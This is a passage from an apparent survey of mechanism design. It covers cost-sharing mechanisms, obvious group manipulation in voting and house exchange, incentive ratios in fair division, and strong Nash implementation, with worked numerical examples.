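Roughgarden and Sundararajan instead use the social cost, which is the cost of the service plus the total value of the people who go without it. Minimising the social cost is the same as maximising the surplus, but ratios of social costs are more informative than ratios of surpluses. In the first example, the social cost is 12 if everyone gets the service and 17.5 if nobody does, so the mechanism's social cost is 1.46 times the minimum.

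The worst possible ratio depends on a property called summability. If the members of a set S join one at a time, each has a share of the cost at the moment she joins. The method is α-summable if these shares add up to at most α × C(S) for every set and every order. When four people split a cost of 12 equally, the shares add up to 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 25, so α is 25/12, or about 2.08.

If the shares cover the cost, the social cost under a Moulin mechanism is at most α times the minimum. The argument is simplest when the mechanism serves nobody. Let S* be the efficient set of users. Each member of S* left because her value was below her share. By cross-monotonicity, that share was no higher than it would have been among only those members of S* who had not yet left. Listing the members in reverse order of departure, we can use summability to show that their values total less than α × C(S*). The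 people outside S* add the same amount to the social cost in both outcomes, so the ratio is at most α.

For every submodular cost function, Shapley shares give an α of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, where k is the number of people in the efficient set. This sum grows like the natural logarithm of k and is about 7.5 for a thousand people. No budget-balanced Moulin mechanism has a better general guarantee for these problems. Charging each person the extra cost they add, in a fixed order, can be much worse. If k people each value the service at just under 12, none of them will pay the full cost of 12 to be the first user, so nobody gets the service and α is almost k.

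The bound also guarantees part of the surplus when the service is clearly worthwhile. For example, if costs are submodular and four people's values add up to four times the cost of serving them all, the mechanism with Shapley shares achieves at least 64% of the maximum surplus.

Losses are larger in other problems, such as the Steiner tree problem, where the operator builds the cheapest network that connects the users to a source. Costs in this problem are generally not submodular. Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that a known Moulin mechanism, which collects at most twice the cost, keeps the social cost within a factor of order (log k)² of the minimum. They also prove that no Moulin mechanism whose revenue stays within a constant factor of the cost can improve on this order.

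Charging less than the full cost can reduce the worst ratio. With n people and submodular costs, dividing the Shapley shares by about √(log n) lowers it from order log n to order √(log n). No Moulin mechanism can do better in general, however large its deficit.

More recent work lets each person receive several services and value different combinations differently. Dobzinski and Ovadia, in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, look for strategy-proof mechanisms that are efficient and cover the cost. *Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains* (2019) gives a budget-balanced mechanism for the case when values and costs are both symmetric and submodular. Its social cost is within a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n of the minimum, which is the best possible factor. For general values, the paper analyses a sequential mechanism that is always budget-balanced but whose social cost can be as high as n times the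 minimum, and it gives conditions under which this ratio is lower.

### How much of the cost can the shares recover?

When costs are not submodular, there may be no cross-monotonic method that covers them. *Cost Sharing Schemes* (Sabharwal 2005), a set of notes from a lecture by Nicole Immorlica, gives an example with three people. It costs 1 to serve any one or two of them and 2 to serve all three. Any two people pay a total of 1 when only they are served, so by cross-monotonicity they pay at most 1 when all three are served. Adding up the payments of the three possible pairs gives at most 3 and counts each person twice, so the three people together pay at most 1.5, which is less than the cost of 2.

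Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) developed a general technique for finding such limits. Their bound for the edge-cover problem is one half. Suppose two teams of n people need hotel rooms. Each room costs 1 and holds at most one person from each team. The shares may never add up to more than the cost.

1. Consider all pairs made up of one person from each team. A pair needs one room, so its members pay at most 1 between them. In at least one of the teams, the average share across all these pairs is therefore at most 1/2. Call it the red team, and the other the blue team.
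2. Now choose a blue person at random and serve her together with the whole red team. No two red people can share a room, so this costs n.
3. By cross-monotonicity, each red person pays no more than she would if she and the blue person were the only guests. On average, the red team therefore pays at most n/2 in total.
4. The blue person pays at most 1, the cost of serving her alone. The expected revenue is therefore at most n/2 + 1, so for some choice of blue person the mechanism recovers little more than half the cost when n is large.

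Each red person is charged the low share she would pay if the blue person were her roommate, but only one of them has the blue person as a roommate.

A similar argument gives the bound for metric facility location, where the operator opens facilities and connects each user to one of them, and connection costs behave like distances. In an example Sabharwal describes, any one member of a certain group could join a large crowd from other groups at a nearby facility, for a share of about 1. But each facility is close to only one member of the group, and connecting any other member costs 3. If the whole group joins the crowd, serving them costs about 3 each, but the method can charge them only about 1 each on average. Immorlica and colleagues show that no cross-monotonic method can guarantee to recover more than a third of the cost, and a known method guarantees a third.

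For other problems, the limit falls towards zero as the number of users k grows. In vertex cover, users are like streets that need a guard, and a guard at a junction can watch every street that meets there. Cross-monotonic shares can recover at most a fraction of order k^(−1/3) of the cost, so the limit halves when the number of streets grows eightfold. In set cover, the operator buys packages that each serve a particular set of people, and the limit is of order k^(−1/2).

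Part of the shortfall would remain even if everyone were honest. Cross-monotonic shares that never exceed the total cost are in the core, meaning that no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. *Cost sharing and strategy-proof mechanisms for set cover games* (2010) shows that no method whose shares are in the core can always recover more than 1/ln n of the cost of set cover, where n is the number of people. For edge cover, shares in the core can recover two thirds of the cost, and requiring cross-monotonicity lowers this to one half.

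### Offering prices one at a time

Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms*, recover more of the cost by requiring only weak group strategy-proofness. Their acyclic mechanisms can quote prices to one person at a time, whereas a Moulin mechanism quotes them to everyone at once. As soon as someone refuses, she leaves for good and a new round begins, so people later in the order never see the prices from the interrupted round.

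One of their examples, with the numbers multiplied by ten, has two users, here called Ann and Beth. If both get the service, Ann pays 5 and Beth pays 10. If only one gets it, she pays 5. These cost shares are not cross-monotonic, because Beth's share falls when Ann leaves. Suppose Ann values the service at 3 and Beth values it at 7.

If Beth gets the first offer, she refuses to pay 10 and leaves. Ann then refuses to pay 5, so nobody gets the service. Beth could do better by claiming a value of 10. She would accept the first offer, Ann would refuse hers, and Beth would get the service for 5 in the next round. If Ann gets the first offer instead, she refuses and leaves before Beth hears the price of 10. Beth then gets the service for 5 without lying.

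A person's share must stay the same when people after her in the order leave. If several people receive offers at the same time, one of them leaving may raise the others' shares but must not lower them. Under these conditions, nobody's offer ever falls.

Because offers never fall, a coalition cannot make all its members strictly better off by misreporting. The first member to answer an offer differently because of the lie cannot gain. If she refuses an offer she would honestly have accepted, she ends up with nothing, and she would have done at least as well by being honest. If she accepts an offer above her true value, all her later offers are also above it, so she cannot profit.

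The strong guarantee can fail. Suppose Ann's value is exactly 5 and she gets the first offer. She accepts, Beth refuses to pay 10, and Ann gets the service and a payoff of zero. If Ann instead claims a value of zero, Beth gets the service for 5 and gains 2, while Ann loses nothing.

In return, acyclic mechanisms can cover much more of the cost. Mehta and colleagues build them from standard approximation algorithms, and report these bounds:

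| Problem | Most that a Moulin mechanism can guarantee to recover | Recovered by an acyclic mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Steiner tree | 50% | 50% |
| Metric facility location | 33% | 62% |
| Vertex cover | Order k^(−1/3) | 50% |
| Set cover | Order k^(−1/2) | Order 1/log k |

The acyclic mechanisms also keep the social cost within a factor of order log k of the minimum for both vertex cover and set cover, while Moulin mechanisms can do no better than order k^(1/3) for vertex cover and √k for set cover.

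This seems a good trade in most settings. The extra protection of a Moulin mechanism matters when people do favours for friends without getting anything in return. If people can pay for favours, a Moulin mechanism is vulnerable too, as the 2-person's false report in the first example shows.

### Fence monotonicity and the role of ties

Strongly group strategy-proof mechanisms can sometimes recover more of the cost without cross-monotonic shares. In *On Budget-Balanced Group-Strategyproof Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, Immorlica and Pountourakis (2012) found one that recovers the full cost of edge cover, twice as much as any Moulin mechanism can guarantee. They also constructed a set-cover problem in which no strongly group strategy-proof mechanism can always recover more than 18/19 of the cost. For Steiner trees, *More Powerful and Simpler Cost-Sharing Methods* (2004) claims a fast mechanism that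 is group strategy-proof and budget-balanced without cross-monotonic shares.

Such mechanisms have to handle ties carefully. Suppose a person in a set S values the service at exactly her share, so she is indifferent to getting it, and that if she left, some of the others would pay more and some would pay less. Whether or not the mechanism serves her, somebody would prefer the opposite, and she can bring it about by overstating or understating her value, without losing anything herself. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni identified the resulting necessary condition, semi-cross-monotonicity. When one person leaves, the shares of the others cannot rise for some and fall for others.

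This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Pountourakis and Vidali, in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, found the exact condition on the shares, which they call fence monotonicity. It considers what happens when the mechanism must serve everyone in a set L and may serve only people in a larger set U. Person i's minimum share is the lowest she pays in any set between L and U that includes her. For every choice of L and U, the shares must meet three conditions:

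- There is a set between L and U in which everyone pays her minimum share.
- For each person in U but not in L, there is a set between L and U that includes her and in which everyone outside L pays her minimum share.
- If someone would pay less than her minimum share in a subset C of U that leaves out part of L, then we can add one or more of the missing members of L to C so that everyone added pays her minimum share.

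Cross-monotonic shares satisfy all three conditions. Everyone in U pays least when all of U gets the service, which satisfies the first two. No smaller set C gives anyone a lower share, so the third never applies.

Pountourakis and Vidali give an example that violates only the first condition. Persons 1 and 2 value the service very highly, and persons 3 and 4 each value it at exactly 30. When both 1 and 2 get the service, the shares are as follows.

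| Who gets the service | Share of 1 | Share of 2 | Shares of 3 and 4, if served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 30 | 30 | – |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| All four | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Persons 1 and 2 each have a minimum share of 20, but they never both pay 20. If person 1 pays 30, person 3 can insist on getting the service and person 4 can decline it. Person 1's share then falls to 20, and the two helpers still break even. If person 2 pays 30, persons 3 and 4 can swap roles, so no tie-breaking rule prevents both lies.

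Fence monotonicity identifies which cost shares can work, but the mechanism must also choose whom to serve and break ties correctly. Pountourakis and Vidali give conditions for these choices, though they know of no fast algorithm that works in every case. They argue that earlier characterisations missed some mechanisms by fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance.

They also use their characterisation to show that for some families of cost functions, every strongly group strategy-proof mechanism has arbitrarily poor budget balance. Weakly group strategy-proof mechanisms can avoid this problem. One of them, an acyclic mechanism, offers the service to each person in a fixed order, at the extra cost of adding her to those who have already accepted, so the payments always cover the cost exactly. However, it may leave many people without a service that they would together have been willing to pay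 for.

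## What can be saved by asking for less than full protection?

Settling for the weak guarantee helps a great deal in cost sharing, but in most elections even that guarantee is impossible. A designer might therefore ask for still less, by ignoring lies whose benefit is hard to recognise, coalitions too large to organise, gains too small to matter, or agreements that the members would break.

### Lies that a coalition can recognise as promising

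In 2020, Troyan and Morrill proposed calling a lie obvious if it improves the best or the worst outcome a person might get. To spot such a lie, she has to know which outcomes each report leaves possible, but not what the others will report. Arribillaga and colleagues extend this idea to coalitions whose members know each other's preferences. A joint lie is an obvious group manipulation if at least one of these conditions holds:

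- Honesty leaves open some outcome that every member likes less than everything the lie leaves open.
- The lie leaves open some outcome that every member likes more than everything honesty leaves open.

Suppose seven people vote under plurality rule, and four of them form a coalition. Two of the four favour X, two favour Y, and all four rank Z last. If they vote honestly, Z wins when the three outsiders all vote for Z. If all four vote for X, X wins however the outsiders vote. The lie rules out the coalition's worst outcome, so it is an obvious manipulation.

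An obvious lie may still be a mistake. If the outsiders all vote for Y, honest voting elects Y, and the two members who favour Y will regret voting for X. "Obvious" means only that the members can tell from the possible outcomes that the lie might help them all. For three or more alternatives, Arribillaga and colleagues show that an obvious lie can benefit every member under every rule with the same possible outcomes for each of the coalition's reports. If a lie is not obvious, at least one such rule never lets it benefit them all.

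### Which voting rules pass?

Many manipulable voting rules have no obvious manipulations by individuals, because one voter can rarely rule out any outcome, but coalitions have more influence. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that with three or more alternatives, any rule that uses only the voters' first choices and lets every alternative win has an obvious group manipulation unless it is a dictatorship.

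The proof starts with a coalition that can rule out Z by some joint report. Any other joint report in which no member puts Z first must also rule out Z, because otherwise members who honestly made that report and ranked Z last would have an obvious reason to lie. Arribillaga and colleagues use this to show that the winner's supporters always include a group that can elect her whatever everyone else does. A coalition whose members all prefer another outcome contains none of these supporters, so it cannot change the result. The rule is therefore weakly group strategy-proof and, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, must be a dictatorship.

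Using voters' full rankings rarely helps a rule avoid obvious group manipulations. A rule satisfies the majority criterion if it elects any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. Suppose three groups of voters, any two of which form a majority, have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If A wins, the second and third groups both prefer C and can guarantee that C wins by ranking C first. The same argument applies if B or C wins. Every rule that satisfies the criterion therefore has an obvious group manipulation when there are at least three voters and at least three candidates, except possibly with four voters and three candidates.

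Four voters cannot form three such groups, because two groups of one make up only half the electorate. With a fourth alternative, a cycle of four rankings works instead, because whichever alternative wins, three of the four voters prefer the same other alternative to it.

With exactly four voters and three alternatives, some attractive rules have no obvious group manipulation. Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point for a first place, t for a second and 0 for a third. Arribillaga and colleagues show that such a rule has this property if and only if t is at least 1/2 and less than 2/3. If t is lower, two voters with the same last choice can stop it from winning by agreeing on which alternative to rank first. If t is higher, second places are worth too much. For example, suppose t is 0.7 and three voters share the ranking ABC. If they vote honestly and the fourth voter ranks B first and A last,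 B wins by 3.1 points to 3. If one of the three moves B to last place, A wins however the fourth voter votes.

The Borda rule, with t equal to 1/2, passes in this small electorate, but groups can still manipulate it. Suppose two voters rank the candidates ABC and the other two have BCA and BAC. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, B beats A by 6 to 5. If the first two voters bury B by reporting ACB, A wins with 5 points to B's 4. This lie is not obvious, because it could backfire. If the other two had reported CAB and CBA, honest ballots from the first two would have elected A, while burying B would have elected C. A coalition that has seen a good poll may know it does not face this risk.

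Some rules have no obvious group manipulation only because nobody can predict what their votes will do. Suppose an odd number of people choose between X and Y, and Y wins if an odd number of them vote for Y. Any voter who knows the other votes can choose the winner, so the rule is not strategy-proof. But no coalition smaller than the whole group can rule out either result, and if everyone wants the same alternative, it wins. The rule therefore has no obvious group manipulation. This seems a serious weakness in the criterion, since few people would want to be governed by such a rule.

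### A sharper test for house exchange

The criterion is more useful for exchanging houses. Doi and colleagues first show that its individual version hardly distinguishes between rules. A rule is pair efficient if it never leaves two people who would both gain by swapping their assignments. If people may rank any house first, no individually rational and pair-efficient rule gives a person an obvious manipulation. Whatever she reports, the others may all want to keep their own houses, which leaves her with hers. In the best case, the owner of her favourite house wants hers and everyone else wants to stay put, so honesty gets her the favourite.

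Suppose person 1 ranks the houses 2, 1, 3, person 2 ranks them 3, 2, 1, and person 3 ranks them 1, 3, 2. Top trading cycles gives everyone her favourite through a three-way trade. Now consider a rule that always follows top trading cycles, except that with these rankings everyone keeps her own house. The rule is pair efficient, because no two people here both want to swap, and it passes the individual test. But if person 3 claims the ranking 1, 2, 3, the rule makes the three-way trade and all three gain. The lie is not obvious for person 3 alone, because honesty can also get her house 1, her favourite, and never leaves her with anything worse than her own house, while the lie could leave her with house 2, her last choice. It becomes obvious when all three act together, because there are no outsiders whose reports they could be uncertain about.

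Doi and colleagues prove that top trading cycles is the only individually rational and pair-efficient rule with no obvious group manipulation. Their criterion follows the strong test, so it also counts lies that help some members and hurt none. The theorem is a good argument for top trading cycles, because any other rule that meets these two basic requirements allows a manipulation that a coalition could find without knowing what outsiders will report.

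Demoor and others (2026) independently studied groups in the same market, but in their version, as Doi and colleagues describe it, only one person lies. She belongs to a fixed group and knows what its other members will report.

### How large does the coalition have to be?

A designer may not need to worry about coalitions that include most of the electorate. A coalition of fewer than half the voters has no obvious manipulation under any rule that satisfies the majority criterion, because the outsiders are a majority and can elect any candidate. Every outcome therefore remains possible whatever the coalition reports.

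This threshold is sharp when the number of voters n is odd. In the cycle of rankings above, a majority always prefers another candidate to the winner, and any (n + 1)/2 of its members can guarantee that candidate's election. When n is even, Arribillaga and colleagues leave open whether coalitions of exactly half the voters can manipulate every such rule. Such coalitions can manipulate plurality, where half the voters can guarantee the election of a candidate who wins all ties.

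Other rules have different thresholds. The results below are for nine voters, unrestricted preferences and at least three alternatives (four if people vote on separate issues).

| Rule | Largest coalition size that is always safe from obvious manipulation |
|---|---|
| Plurality, or any other rule satisfying the majority criterion | 4 |
| Median of the first choices | 4 |
| Separate votes on several issues, each needing 5 of 9 votes | 4 |
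| Separate votes on several issues, each needing 6 of 9 votes | 3 |
| Separate votes on several issues, one of which needs all 9 votes | 0 |
| One voter decides unless the other eight agree on something else | 7 |
| Dictatorship | 9 |

A higher quota makes a proposal harder to pass but easier to block. With nine voters, any four can block a proposal that needs six votes, and any one can block a proposal that needs all nine. When an odd number of people vote on several issues, a simple majority on each therefore gives the best protection a quota can offer.

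The rule with one privileged voter protects against coalitions of up to n − 2 people, but not against n − 1. Suppose the other eight voters are split between A and B, and all rank C last. The privileged voter can choose C if they vote honestly, but not if they all vote for A. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that a rule must be a dictatorship if it uses only first choices, never selects an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative, and protects against coalitions of up to n − 1. Protection against large coalitions here comes from giving one person most of the power, which is a serious drawback.

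These thresholds are much higher than the square-root threshold for close elections, mainly because they assume that a coalition doesn't know how other people vote. With a million voters, no coalition of 499,999 has an obvious manipulation under plurality. But if the votes are random and there are three candidates, a few thousand people who know the other votes can almost always change the winner.

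### How much can a coalition gain?

Another approach is to let people gain by lying but limit how much they gain. The incentive ratio of a mechanism is the largest factor by which one person can multiply the value of what she gets by lying. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends this ratio to coalitions of up to c people in two ways. The group incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a coalition's lies can multiply every member's value. The strong group incentive ratio is the largest factor by which they can multiply one member's value without leaving any member worse off.

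The comparison covers three ways of dividing goods among people. Maximum Nash welfare splits goods to maximise the product of everyone's values. Probabilistic serial also splits goods. Everyone "eats" her favourite available good at the same speed and moves on to the next when it runs out. Round-robin is for goods that cannot be split, which people take turns picking one at a time.

| | Maximum Nash welfare | Probabilistic serial | Round-robin |
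|---|---|---|---|
| One person lies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Group ratio, up to c liars | 2 | c + 1 | c + 1 |
| Strong group ratio, up to c liars | c + 1 | c + 1 | Unbounded if c is at least 2 |

All three look equally safe against a single liar, but they differ against coalitions. Round-robin can fail with only two people and two goods. Suppose Ann picks first and values both goods at 1, while Beth values the first at 100 and the second at 1. If Ann takes the first good, Beth gets 1. If Ann takes the second instead, she loses nothing and Beth gets 100. We can replace 100 with any number, so there is no limit to how much Beth can gain.

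Ann can also gain from coordinating with Beth, rather than just being indifferent. Suppose there are six goods, which Ann values at 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 0. Beth ranks them in the same order, but values the first at 1,000 and the others at about 1 each. If both pick honestly, Ann gets goods worth 10 + 8 + 5 = 23. If Ann leaves the first good to Beth, and Beth leaves her the fourth in return, Ann gets 9 + 8 + 7 = 24, and Beth's total rises from about 3 to about 1,002.

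Under probabilistic serial, Beth could not have been so badly off without help. In the example with two goods, she and Ann would each have eaten half of the first good, so Beth would have had 50.5 on her own, and Ann's help would only about double that. The two methods are otherwise closely related. Huang and colleagues show that probabilistic serial gives the same result as round-robin when each good is first cut into enough equal pieces.

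Maximum Nash welfare does best because it works like a market in which everybody has one unit of money. Suppose c members lie and none of them loses, with each member's values scaled so that her share under honest reports is worth 1. Their total gain is at most what their additional goods would have cost at the honest prices. If the lie lowers the price of a good, outsiders still spend at least as much on it as before, so the members get no more of it. The prices of the other goods are no lower than before, and the members have only c units to spend on them, so their total gain is at most c. A gain of c shared equally would double each member's value, and a member who got all of it would end with c + 1.

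A coalition can get close to these limits. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 goods. Ann and Beth value every good at 1. The other 98 people value the first two goods at 0 and the rest at 1. If everyone reports honestly, each person can get one good, with the first two going to Ann and Beth. If Ann and Beth both report that the first two are worthless to them, the mechanism splits the other 98 equally among all 100 people and may give the unclaimed two to anyone. If Ann and Beth get one each, both end up with a value of 1.98. If Ann gets 1.98 of the two goods and Beth gets 0.02, Ann ends up with 2.96 and Beth still has 1.

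This result depends on favourable tie-breaking, and the ratios describe worst cases. They also don't measure the effect on people who did not lie. In the example, each of the other 98 loses only 0.02, but together they lose as much as Ann and Beth gain. A low ratio is most useful when lying is difficult or risky, because people may then decide that doubling their share is not worth the trouble. If doubling it would be worth a great deal to them, the bound gives little assurance that they will be honest.

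### Would the members keep their agreement?

Barberà, Berga and Moreno suggested in 2017 that we count only credible deviations from the truth, which leaves out joint lies that the members would not carry through. The idea resembles coalition-proofness. In the vote trade between two issues, voter 1 supports issue B only to get voter 2's help with issue A. Once voter 2 has promised to vote for both, voter 1 can raise her gain from 2 to 3 by voting against B. Voter 2 has the same temptation, so the trade is not credible without a way to enforce it.

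The two supporters of the public project have no such temptation, so the pivotal mechanism remains vulnerable even if we count only credible lies.

Credibility can also depend on whether members may defect in groups. In the log-roll over three projects, each project has one vote more than it needs, so no voter can profit by backing out alone, but two can profit by backing out together. Anyone who applies this standard has to decide which defections to allow and consider that members who will need each other again, such as legislators, may keep a promise they would otherwise break.

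*Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2025) gives a more worrying example. Residents report which public projects they object to in each of several rounds. The rule picks the one project with the fewest objections in each round, which minimises the total number of times that residents get a project they object to. This rule is strategy-proof because each round is separate, and a resident who lies can only add objections to projects she accepts or remove them from those she objects to, neither of which helps her.

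Groups can still manipulate it. Suppose five residents choose between X and Y in each of three rounds. Residents 1, 2 and 3 each object to X in one round, a different one for each, and never to Y. Residents 4 and 5 object to Y in every round. If everyone is honest, X has one objection and Y has two in each round, so X wins all three. If the first three residents claim to object to X every time, X has three objections and Y has two in each round, so Y wins all three.

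| | Bad rounds for residents 1, 2 and 3 | Bad rounds for residents 4 and 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1 each | 0 each | 3 |
| Residents 1, 2 and 3 lie | 0 each | 3 each | 6 |

All three liars gain, so the rule fails even the weak test. Their lies also double the total burden, which the rule was meant to minimise. The honest and dishonest reports each have only one outcome with the smallest total, so any rule that minimises the total gives the same result, however it breaks ties.

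The other relaxations do not help here. The agreement is credible, because each liar already has no bad rounds and cannot do better by breaking it. The lie is also obvious, since three objections to X guarantee that Y wins whatever the other two residents report. Three neighbours who each dislike one round could easily find this lie, even though Elkind and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given group has a lie that benefits all its members is NP-complete.

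## What can a designer achieve if groups may leave an equilibrium together?

Every approach so far is meant to give people a reason to report honestly. A designer can also use implementation, which means building a game in which people may lie, as long as every equilibrium leads to an outcome she wants. Most of the theory assumes that the participants know each other's preferences and the designer does not.

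Let f(R) be the set of outcomes the designer would accept when the participants' preferences are R. A mechanism implements f in Nash equilibrium if, for every R, its Nash equilibria produce all the outcomes in f(R) and no others. The definitions for groups use strong Nash or coalition-proof Nash equilibria instead.

A strategy-proof rule may fail this test, because it can have bad equilibria as well as the honest one. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) mentions median rules as an example. Suppose three voters have peaks at 2, 5 and 9, but all report 9. The median is 9 instead of 5, and nobody can change it alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because the voters with peaks at 2 and 5 can both report 5 and do better. With an odd number of voters, a majority always prefers the true median to any other outcome and can get it if they all report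 it, so every strong Nash equilibrium produces the true median.

Coalitions help the designer here by removing bad equilibria. The difficulty is that they can remove good ones too.

### Maskin monotonicity

A rule is Maskin monotonic if an acceptable outcome stays acceptable whenever preferences change without that outcome falling in anybody's ranking. Formally, let Lᵢ(a, R) be the set of outcomes that person i ranks at or below a under preferences R. If a is in f(R) and Lᵢ(a, R) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, R*) for every i, then a must be in f(R*).

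Plurality rule violates this condition:

| Number of voters | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ABC | ABC |
| 2 | BCA | BCA |
| 2 | CBA | BCA |

Before the change, A wins with three votes, against two for each of the other options. After it, B wins by four votes to three. But A has not fallen in anyone's ranking, since the two voters who changed their minds ranked it last both times.

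No mechanism can therefore implement plurality in Nash equilibrium. If one did, some equilibrium would produce A before the change. Anyone who prefers some outcome to A after the change also preferred it before, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and still produce A, although the designer now wants B. *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Maskin, 1978) applies the same argument to groups. A coalition whose members would all gain by deviating after the change would also have gained before it, so monotonicity is necessary for strong Nash implementation as well.

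The condition is very demanding for rules that always accept exactly one outcome. If people may have any preferences, a designer can implement such a rule in Nash equilibrium only if it is strategy-proof, which makes it a dictatorship when there are three or more possible outcomes. To avoid dictatorship in that case, the designer has to use a rule that sometimes accepts more than one outcome.

### One dissenter

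Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, proves that with at least three participants, a designer can implement any monotonic rule that satisfies a condition called no veto power. This condition means that an outcome is acceptable whenever all participants, or all but one, rank it first.

In the standard mechanism, everyone names a preference profile and an outcome. If they all name the same profile R and the same outcome a from f(R), the mechanism selects a. If one person dissents, she can get another outcome b only if, according to the R that the others reported, she likes b no better than a.

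When the report R is true, a dissenter cannot gain. Suppose instead that R is false and a is unacceptable under the true preferences. By monotonicity, somebody truly prefers an outcome b to a, although R ranks b at or below a for her. She can dissent and get b, so the false report is not an equilibrium. If several people dissent, each names a whole number, and whoever names the highest chooses the outcome.

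Two people who dissent together can exploit this last rule to get any outcome they both prefer. To withstand groups, a mechanism has to restrict what every coalition can get by dissenting. The coalition of all participants can still choose any outcome the mechanism can produce. *Behavioral strong implementation* (Hayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2023) explains that every strong Nash equilibrium is therefore weakly efficient, meaning that no available outcome would make everyone strictly better off.

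### Why no veto power causes trouble

Maskin shows that the no-veto-power condition can be incompatible with strong Nash implementation. Suppose three people have the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA, and a strong equilibrium produces A. The second and third people both prefer C to A. Since they cannot get C by deviating together, the first person's strategy must block C whatever they do.

Now suppose the first person ranks C last and the other two rank it first. The no-veto-power condition requires C to be acceptable, so some equilibrium must produce it. But the first person could switch to her blocking strategy and get something she prefers. The argument is the same if the original equilibrium produces B or C. Maskin's version covers every case with at least three alternatives and at least as many alternatives as people. With only two alternatives, implementation can be possible. For example,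 simple majority voting among three people implements majority rule in strong Nash equilibrium.

Some designers want everyone to have a veto, for example so that no change leaves anyone worse off than the status quo. They can have everyone name an outcome, and keep the status quo unless all name the same one. Any efficient outcome that nobody likes less than the status quo is then a strong equilibrium outcome, because a coalition that leaves anyone out can only restore the status quo, and no alternative is better for everyone. No other outcome can be a strong equilibrium outcome, because anyone who prefers the status quo can force it, and the whole group can switch to any outcome they all prefer. Maskin proves that if people may have any preferences, this is the only rule implementable in strong Nash equilibrium that never leaves anyone worse off than the status quo. The rule can still allow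 very unequal outcomes.

### What each coalition can reach

In 1991, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen found a necessary and sufficient condition for strong Nash implementation. Their paper, *Implementation under strong equilibrium. A complete characterization*, adapts the approach used for Nash implementation, which looks at the outcomes that people can reach by deviating.

Suppose that a strong equilibrium produces a when preferences are R. For each coalition C, let O(C) be the set of outcomes that C can reach while everyone else keeps playing the same strategies. These sets must have the following properties:

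- O(C) contains a, and a larger coalition that includes C can reach everything in O(C).
- For every outcome b in O(C), at least one member of C likes b no better than a. In symbols, O(C) is a subset of the union of Lᵢ(a, R) over all members i of C.
- If the second property still holds for every coalition when preferences change to R*, then a must be in f(R*), because the same strategies are still a strong equilibrium.

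Monotonicity follows from the second and third properties. A complete condition must also rule out bad equilibria in which people send conflicting messages. Hayashi and colleagues describe the existing characterisations as unintuitive and hard to check in some settings.

*A simple sufficient condition for strong implementation* (Korpela, 2013) offers a simpler test. It applies when there is an outcome that everyone always ranks below all the others and the designer never accepts, such as leaving everybody unmatched in a matching market. The rule must be weakly efficient and satisfy the axiom of sufficient reason, which says that if a is in f(R) and Lᵢ(a, R) ⊆ Lᵢ(b, R*) for every i, then b is in f(R*). That is, the rule must accept b if, for each person, b now ranks above everything that a used to rank above. Setting b equal to a gives Maskin monotonicity.

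*Strong implementation with partially honest individuals* (Savva, 2018) describes Korpela's mechanism, in which each person names an outcome, a preference profile and a whole number, and may raise a flag to dissent.

1. If nobody raises a flag and everyone names the same R and the same a from f(R), the mechanism selects a.
2. If some people raise flags and the others agree on R and a, the dissenter with the highest number proposes an outcome. The mechanism selects it if, according to R, at least one dissenter likes it no better than a. Otherwise it selects a.
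3. If everyone raises a flag, the person with the highest number chooses any outcome.
4. In all other cases, everybody gets the worst outcome.

If R is true, no group of dissenters can all gain under the second step, and weak efficiency means that not everyone can gain under the third. If R is false, each person can raise a flag, name a high number and get any outcome that her ranking in R places at or below a. Each person must therefore like an equilibrium outcome b at least as much as every outcome she could get this way, so b is acceptable by the axiom of sufficient reason. The worst outcome cannot be an equilibrium, because everybody would agree to leave it.

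When being unmatched is the worst outcome for everyone, Korpela's conditions cover the rule that accepts every stable matching. But in all but the smallest markets, a designer cannot implement the rule that accepts only the best stable matching for the men, even in Nash equilibrium.

Savva shows that a small taste for honesty removes this obstacle. Suppose each participant tells the truth unless lying would get her a better outcome. In Korpela's mechanism, a person who names a false profile can then switch to the true one without changing the outcome, so no equilibrium contains a false profile. Monotonicity is no longer necessary, and the designer can implement the men's best stable matching. If preferences are strict and there is a suitable worst outcome, weak efficiency is enough for implementation. These results depend on every participant having this taste for honesty and on the designer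 knowing it.

### When the designer does not know who can coordinate

In 1996, Sang-Chul Suh extended Dutta and Sen's characterisation to settings where only certain coalitions can form and the designer knows which. If she does not know, she may want a single mechanism that implements f in both Nash and strong Nash equilibrium. Suh studied this problem in 1997.

This "double implementation" requires every acceptable outcome to come from a strong equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium to produce an acceptable outcome. The mechanism then works whichever coalitions can form, since any profile that resists all coalitions also resists a limited set of them, and any profile that resists a limited set is a Nash equilibrium. It also works for coalition-proof equilibrium, which lies between Nash and strong Nash equilibrium. The median rule fails this requirement because the Nash equilibrium in which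 everyone reports 9 produces an unacceptable outcome.

### Peleg's elimination procedures

In 1978, Bezalel Peleg described voting rules that always have a strong Nash equilibrium that elects the same alternative as honest ballots would. Each alternative has a positive whole-number weight, and the weights add up to one more than the number of voters.

1. Find an alternative that enough voters rank last to match or exceed its weight.
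2. Remove it, along with as many of those voters as its weight.
3. Repeat with the remaining voters and alternatives until only one alternative is left.

Suppose that five voters choose between A, B and C, each with a weight of 2.

| Voter | True ranking | Ballot in one strong equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | ABC |
| 2 | ABC | ABC |
| 3 | BCA | BCA |
| 4 | BAC | BCA |
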